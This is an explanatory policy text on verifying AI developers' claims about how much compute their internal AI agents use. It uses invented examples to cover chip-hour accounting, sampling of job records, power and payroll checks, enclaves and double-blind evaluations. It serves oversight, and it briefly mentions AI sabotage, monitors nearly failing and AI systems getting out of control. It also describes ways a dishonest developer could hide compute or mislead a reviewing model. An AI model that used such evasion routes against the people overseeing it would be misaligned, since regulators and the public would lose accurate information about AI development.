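One solution is to have different organisations handle statistics and verification. The statistical body would make a confidentiality promise that employees can understand, backed by a law like the one that followed the St. Regis case.

The drawbacks come from the industry's small size. Two organisations would compete for the same few experts, and the statistical body might be unable to publish totals for so few developers. If a developer gave the two bodies different compute figures, nobody would be allowed to compare them.

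#### One body with separate teams

A single organisation could instead keep two teams with separate files. The teams could share definitions, training and security, and the developer would need to answer technical questions only once. The organisation could also build its industry averages from verified numbers, which would address the main weakness of voluntary statistics.

The promise would then depend on an internal barrier that outsiders can't see. Managers would supervise both teams, and staff would move between them. At PwC Australia, confidentiality agreements did not stop secrets from reaching colleagues who could profit from them. The FAA turned to NASA because pilots wouldn't have trusted an FAA office, which is fairly direct evidence that people who supply sensitive information care which organization receives it.

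If the verifier has any power to punish, it is therefore better to keep it separate from the statistical body, and the type of evidence should determine which of them collects it. A verifier with a right of access can demand job logs, invoices and payroll records, which exist whether or not employees are candid. A statistical body is more useful for what people know but have not written down, such as how often they accept an AI's research plan without checking it, or how many times a monitor nearly failed. It could publish ranges or trends where exact totals would expose a company. MITRE's pool of airline data suggests that such a body could be a nonprofit rather than a new agency.

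The statistical body would need one publicly announced exception to confidentiality, for evidence of serious and imminent danger. NASA already passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The exception would lead some employees to say less, but a body that knew an AI system was out of control and kept quiet would permanently lose public support.

While evaluation remains voluntary, one organisation may be enough to both collect candid interviews and examine records. METR's staff can do both in the same study because METR can't fine anyone. Combining the two roles would be harder to defend if a law attached penalties to METR's findings.

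### The case for publishing more instead

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Outsiders first need much more concrete evidence. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy good safety practices, which they now learn about mainly from public documents. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

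Cotra believes that a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face hack can interpret the events about as well as someone who worked on the investigation, even though METR didn't publish everything. Readers of METR's report on research speed are in a much worse position.

The argument is strongest for safety practices, where copying does good, and weaker for research speed, where copying could speed up the whole industry. An intermediary can at least tell readers whether a company is withholding the right things. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR did not similarly endorse the redactions in its 2026 study, and readers can take that omission into account.

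Publication can also follow confidential review. Details of an AI training method lose commercial value quickly, so a developer could agree to release most of the redacted evidence after perhaps two years. Readers could then check the evaluator's judgement, though too late to affect the decisions it was meant to inform.

### The risk of false assurance

A weak check can be worse than none if people relax because of it. Gyges calls METR's role at Anthropic a fig leaf and suspects that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision serves to ward off real regulation. Financial auditing gives some reason to worry about false reassurance. Many people believe a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors offer only reasonable assurance and, as Brundage and colleagues note, have a weak record of detecting deliberate deception. METR said of its 2025 sabotage review that its practices would not withstand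 a developer that tried to game them.

Clear labels would reduce the danger. A report could state its assurance level and list the requests the developer refused. It could also carry an expiry date, since Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, an estimate of research speed from October 2026 might mislead readers by the following spring. Labels would help careful readers but have less effect on a politician looking for a reason not to act.

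It is unclear whether voluntary evaluation delays regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has asked Congress to put embedded evaluators into law, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that the company wants them as a substitute for regulation. METR's published criticisms also gave supporters of regulation evidence they would not otherwise have had. The suspicion would be stronger if developers opposed a binding law by arguing that they already had evaluators inside their companies.

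### Inspectors who serve their own governments

Developers and foreign states have reason to worry that an inspector also works for a government with other aims. American intelligence used the UN's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop, and the US government used confidential census records against Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Chinese and American developers would expect the same from inspectors from the other country.

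Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors on the grounds that rival governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, and that spreading authority among private firms makes politically motivated investigations less likely. But private evaluators are also tied to particular countries. All the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for the field, are in the United States or Britain. China requires companies to store important data in the country and get approval before sending it abroad, and American rules restrict access from China to American data.

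The IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors and sends coded samples to laboratories in several countries, so no single government controls the result. A mixed team could examine AI developers in the same way, with each side's specialists checking the other's measurements. Such a team would be slow to assemble and would offer little protection if one member reported secretly to an intelligence service.

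Even without an intermediary, a government can use subpoenas or emergency powers to get records from a developer in its own country. A statute that limits what inspectors may collect and requires them to delete it afterwards would at least leave less for a later government to seize.

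## A worked example: checking a developer's compute and staffing figures

Suppose an AI developer reports that its own AI agents used only a small part of its computing power last month, and that it employs no more researchers than it did a year ago. It lets an outside evaluator check both claims. The developer, its rivals and all their figures are invented.

### Adding up the chip-hours

The developer says it has 100,000 AI chips. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the chips can supply 72 million chip-hours. The developer reports how it used them:

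| Use | Million chip-hours (invented) |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30 |
| Training models | 20 |
| Research experiments | 10 |
| Internal AI agents | 5 |
| Idle | 3 |
| **Total reported** | **68** |
| **Total available** | **72** |
| **Unexplained** | **4** |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes this compute accounting for checking treaties. If the declared uses explain nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret project on those chips. Chip-hours are a convenient unit because cloud companies already bill by them and electricity meters on the servers can help count them.

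The evaluator can judge the gap the way nuclear inspectors judge a material balance. Suppose the measurement has a standard error of 2% of the total, or 1.44 million chip-hours. Setting the alarm level at 1.645 times that, or 2.37 million, keeps false alarms to 5%. The 4 million unexplained chip-hours are well above that level, so the evaluator asks about them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as jobs that crashed before the system logged them.

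Smaller amounts are harder to detect. If the developer hid 2 million chip-hours, the gap would exceed the alarm level only about 40% of the time. The chance of detection reaches 95% only at about 4.7 million hidden chip-hours, which is what 6,600 chips can supply in a month and nearly as much as the developer reports for all its internal agents.

A 2% error may also be optimistic. Counting how long chips were running is fairly easy, but it is harder to tell whether a declared job needed all the hours the developer attributes to it. Baker and colleagues note that jobs use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's maximum speed. One of their methods uses the number of calculations in a declared training run to work out how many chip-hours the run would need if the developer used its chips efficiently.

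Suppose the 20 million chip-hours of training ran at 40% of maximum speed. An evaluator who assumes that a competent developer reaches 50% will calculate that the run needed 16 million and wrongly suspect that the other 4 million are unaccounted for. But if the evaluator accepts a claim of 40% when the true speed was 50%, a dishonest developer can hide 4 million chip-hours of other work. Even an honest declaration can be too low. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ calculations may have involved 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

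### Work under the wrong label

Suppose the developer traces the missing 4 million chip-hours to crashed training jobs, and the evaluator confirms this. The reported uses now add up to 72 million, but they can still be wrong:

| Use (million chip-hours, invented) | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30 | 25 |
| Training models | 24 | 24 |
| Research experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Internal AI agents | 5 | 10 |
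| Idle | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **72** | **72** |

The developer has labelled 5 million chip-hours of its agents' work as customer service. This leaves no gap in the totals, so better measurement wouldn't expose it. The developer reported that its agents used a sixth as much compute as its customers, but the true ratio was two-fifths. The error hides the shift towards internal use that Chan and colleagues treat as a sign of automation. It could be accidental, for example if employees' coding agents run on the same servers as paying customers' requests.

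To find such errors, the evaluator can check a random sample of job records, much as financial auditors sample invoices. If 1% of jobs have the wrong label, the chance that a sample of 299 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 95%

The sample can be about the same size whether the developer ran 100,000 jobs or 10 million. The evaluator has to draw it, because a developer that chose the records could leave out the bad ones. The developer must also be unable to change the records after learning which ones the evaluator wants.

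*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to prevent such changes. The developer keeps the records but gives the evaluator a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The evaluator later picks some of the codes at random and asks for the records behind them. The developer can't predict which records it will have to produce, so it risks getting caught with every false one.

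The evaluator must also be able to recognise a wrong label. The word "customer" in a job record proves little until someone traces the job to a paying account or an employee's login. If the evaluator recognises only half the mislabelled jobs in its sample, it needs to sample 598 jobs for the same 95% chance. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could label jobs as they enter the system, which would at least apply the same rule to every job, but the evaluator would then have to test the software.

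Jobs also vary enormously in size, so a mislabelled 1% of jobs could contain a trivial amount of compute or most of it. Sampling chip-hours is therefore better than sampling jobs, just as auditors sample dollars. The 5 million mislabelled chip-hours are 7% of the total, so a random sample of 42 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 299 would include about 21, and the evaluator could then estimate that the developer had mislabelled roughly 3 to 7 million chip-hours.

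### Records that the developer did not write

Sampling covers only the jobs in the log. If the developer has left out a whole building full of chips, both the balance and the sample may look perfect. The evaluator can look for missing chips and people in other organisations' records:

| Record | Best source | What it can confirm | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The seller | How many chips the developer received, and when | Whether they are running; chips bought through someone else |
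| Power bills | The utility | Whether electricity use fits the declared number of chips | What the chips were doing |
| Cloud invoices | The cloud provider | Chip-hours rented in other companies' data centers | Usually, what the developer used them for |
| Payroll | The payroll processor or tax filings | How many people the developer paid, and how much | What each person worked on; contractors |

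These records are most useful together. Suppose the seller's invoices show that the developer received 108,000 chips, not 100,000. The other 8,000 could be spares in a warehouse, or they could have supplied 5.8 million chip-hours missing from the balance. If a running chip draws 1.4 kilowatts on average, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips would use about 101 gigawatt-hours in the month and 108,000 would use about 109. An electricity bill for 109 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the extra chips were running.

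That inference depends on knowing the average power draw to within a few percent. Baker and colleagues explain that a few standard meters can measure a whole data center, but cooling and other equipment then add to the error. Measuring each chip precisely may require changes to the servers. A dishonest developer could also use a generator that isn't connected to a utility's meter, so someone has to look for hidden cables and generators.

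The cloud invoices matter because rented chips would not appear in the purchase records or the developer's own power bills. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) distinguishes between measuring how much compute a customer used and classifying what kind of work it did. Even without the classification, the total limits how large any single job could have been. If the developer rented 3 million chip-hours, it can't have used them for a secret training run that needed 10 million.

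#### Reading the work from the electricity

More detailed electrical measurements can partly show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted activity, which was answering requests (inference) and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

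The recordings of permitted work were a weak point. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recorded stretches used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem. An evaluator would therefore need to watch the developer make the recordings. The experiment also used one chip and a tiny model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so Kimpson treats it as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

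Such a probe would probably not expose the hypothetical developer's false labels. Internal agents and customers both use the chips for inference, so the two workloads may have very similar electrical signatures. Only records of who requested the work can distinguish them.

#### Counting the researchers

The developer reports 1,000 researchers, the same as last year, and argues that AI must therefore explain its faster progress. Payroll shows 1,100 people in research teams, and invoices from staffing agencies show another 150 contractors, for a total of 1,250. The model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic gives labour a weight of 0.55, so 25% more researchers would make progress about 13% faster even if AI contributed nothing.

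The extra 250 people may not all be researchers. An "engineer" might design experiments or maintain the payroll system, and the evaluator can find out which by interviewing a random sample of staff. To make such interviews safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that an employee could read the company's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. The employee could then tell the evaluator whether the declarations are right, without the evaluator reading them or the employer seeing which ones the employee studied. If every interview took the same time, employees who reported a problem would not stand out.

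These methods can fail if a company confines the truth to a few loyal people. But hiding 250 researchers would be difficult, because their colleagues, managers and payroll staff would all know about them.

### Publishing the result safely

Suppose evaluators complete the same check at two more developers and want to publish the total compute that internal agents used at all three. The figures are 50, 40 and 4 units, which add up to 94. This total fails the p% rule that statistical agencies use, with *p* set at 20. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 40 and conclude that the largest used at most 54. That is only 8% above the true figure, and the rule requires at least 20%.

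A group of five developers that used 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units satisfies the rule. The second-largest can subtract its own 30 from the total of 100, but learns only that the largest used at most 70, which is 75% more than the true 40. The rule assumes that rivals don't share their figures. If the second, third and fourth developers pooled theirs, they would know that the largest used at most 45, only 12.5% above the true figure. The rule also ignores other sources of information, such as leaks and news reports about chip orders.

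| Developers' figures (invented) | Total | Second-largest's upper limit for the largest | Result at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 4 | 94 | 54 | Unsafe |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100 | 70 | Safe |

With only three developers, the evaluators could publish a range instead. If they reported a total of between 75 and 125 units, the second-largest developer could conclude only that the other two together used between 35 and 85. The evaluators should fix the ranges before they see the data, because a range centered on the true total would reveal it. Fixed ranges can still reveal more than intended when a total moves from one range to the next, since readers then know it was near the boundary.

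Delaying disclosure protects compute figures less well than it protects training methods, because a rival that knows how fast a developer was growing can estimate the current figure from an old one. A regulator may also need to know this month whether AI agents are taking over the developer's research.

For a single developer, a yes-or-no finding reveals less than a number. The evaluator might report only whether internal agents used more than 10% of the developer's chip-hours. The developer's figures showed 7%, but the true share was 14%, so an answer based on those figures would be a wrong "no". A yes-or-no answer therefore needs as much checking as a detailed one, and readers are less likely to notice an error in it.

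Several such answers can also together reveal the approximate figure. Seven well-chosen questions would narrow the agents' use to within about 0.6 million chip-hours, out of a total of 72 million, so the parties should agree on the thresholds in advance and limit how many questions the evaluator may ask. Allowing a third answer, "too close to tell", would help when the estimate is near the threshold, as Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up was.

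### Replacing the evaluator with software

All these steps require someone to see the records, and a suitable person may be hard to find. The nonprofit OpenMined points out in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* that organisations with enough expertise to protect an industry's data usually work in that industry, which gives them a conflict of interest. It proposes using hardware and software as the intermediary.

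#### Adding figures that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. The three developers in the first group, A, B and C, could add up their figures by splitting each into three pieces. Each developer keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

| Whose figure | Figure | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
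|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 21 | 12 | 17 |
| B | 40 | 9 | 25 | 6 |
| C | 4 | −10 | 8 | 6 |
| **Sum** | **94** | **20** | **45** | **29** |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums, 20, 45 and 29, add up to 94. Real systems choose the pieces at random from a huge range of numbers, so that one piece reveals nothing about the original figure. Each developer's figure stays hidden from the evaluator and the other developers, but B can still subtract its own 40 from 94 to get the other two developers' combined total. The developers therefore still need a rule for disclosing the result. The method is practical for sums but can be very slow for complicated calculations.

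#### Locked sections of a chip

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a process called attestation shows which software an enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a hash of the software. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. If both sides have read the software and the hash matches, they know what will happen to their data before they send it.

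The protection fails if the secrets leak, the software has a flaw, or the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner conspire. The two sides therefore still rely on other organisations, though neither has to show them its records.

An enclave could do much of the hypothetical evaluator's routine work. It could hold the job records, invoices and payroll, calculate the gap, draw the sample, and release only the answer to an agreed question. OpenMined suggests that an auditor first write the code using fake records in the same format as the real ones, then ask the data holder to approve it. However, this approval step would let a developer refuse awkward questions.

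Reading the sampled records takes more judgement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which publicly downloadable AI models process private documents inside an enclave, while a model from a different vendor supervises them. Such a system might sort job records into internal and customer work without a person reading them. But the paper reports tests on sets of only 250 documents, and an AI company would know better than most how to word a record so that a model misreads it.

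#### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use of an enclave to test a company's secret AI model with another organisation's secret questions. Previously, either the evaluators had to send their questions to the developer, where they could end up in the training data and inflate later scores, or the developer had to hand over its model, which it could then lose to thieves or rivals. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the model and Google could not see the questions.

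The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and commercial. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own questions about harmful content. Both tests ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts these tests with OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which used only a public model and public data.

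The 2026 test still required considerable trust in Google. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, report that removing all of the company's proprietary code from the enclave would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that handled its questions. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The encryption slowed the computing by less than 5%, and the main burden was the legal agreements and code review. An evaluator who wanted to put a developer's job logs in an enclave would probably face similar negotiations.

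#### True and complete inputs

Secure computation and enclaves protect data during use, but they do not show that the data were true or complete when entered. If the invented developer enters its false labels, the enclave will correctly calculate from them that agents used 7% of the chip-hours and sign a certificate that it ran the right software. That certificate could make the false figure more convincing. Attestation in the Gemini test could likewise show which software ran, but it would not by itself prove that the uploaded model was the one customers use.

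Proposals for compute verification try to solve this by collecting evidence at the chips, before the developer can edit it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would issue a receipt for each job without revealing its contents. The receipts would have to add up to the data center's capacity, and the processor could confirm that a chip had been idle. This would automate the compute balance and make it harder for the developer to invent jobs.

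Cankaya would instead attach simple devices to the network cables between existing servers to record hashes of the data passing through. A sealed system would later examine random samples of the data. Cankaya designed this for rival governments that trust neither each other nor each other's chips, and hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. The design needs guards or cameras to prevent tampering with the devices. It is still a draft, and Cankaya asks other experts to find its mistakes.

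Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine on-chip features, network taps and electrical sensors with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They expect that people could get around the technical methods until much more research is done, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation. None of the devices would detect chips in a building that the evaluator doesn't know about. To find those, someone would still have to compare the seller's deliveries with the power bills and ask staff where the other 8,000 chips are.
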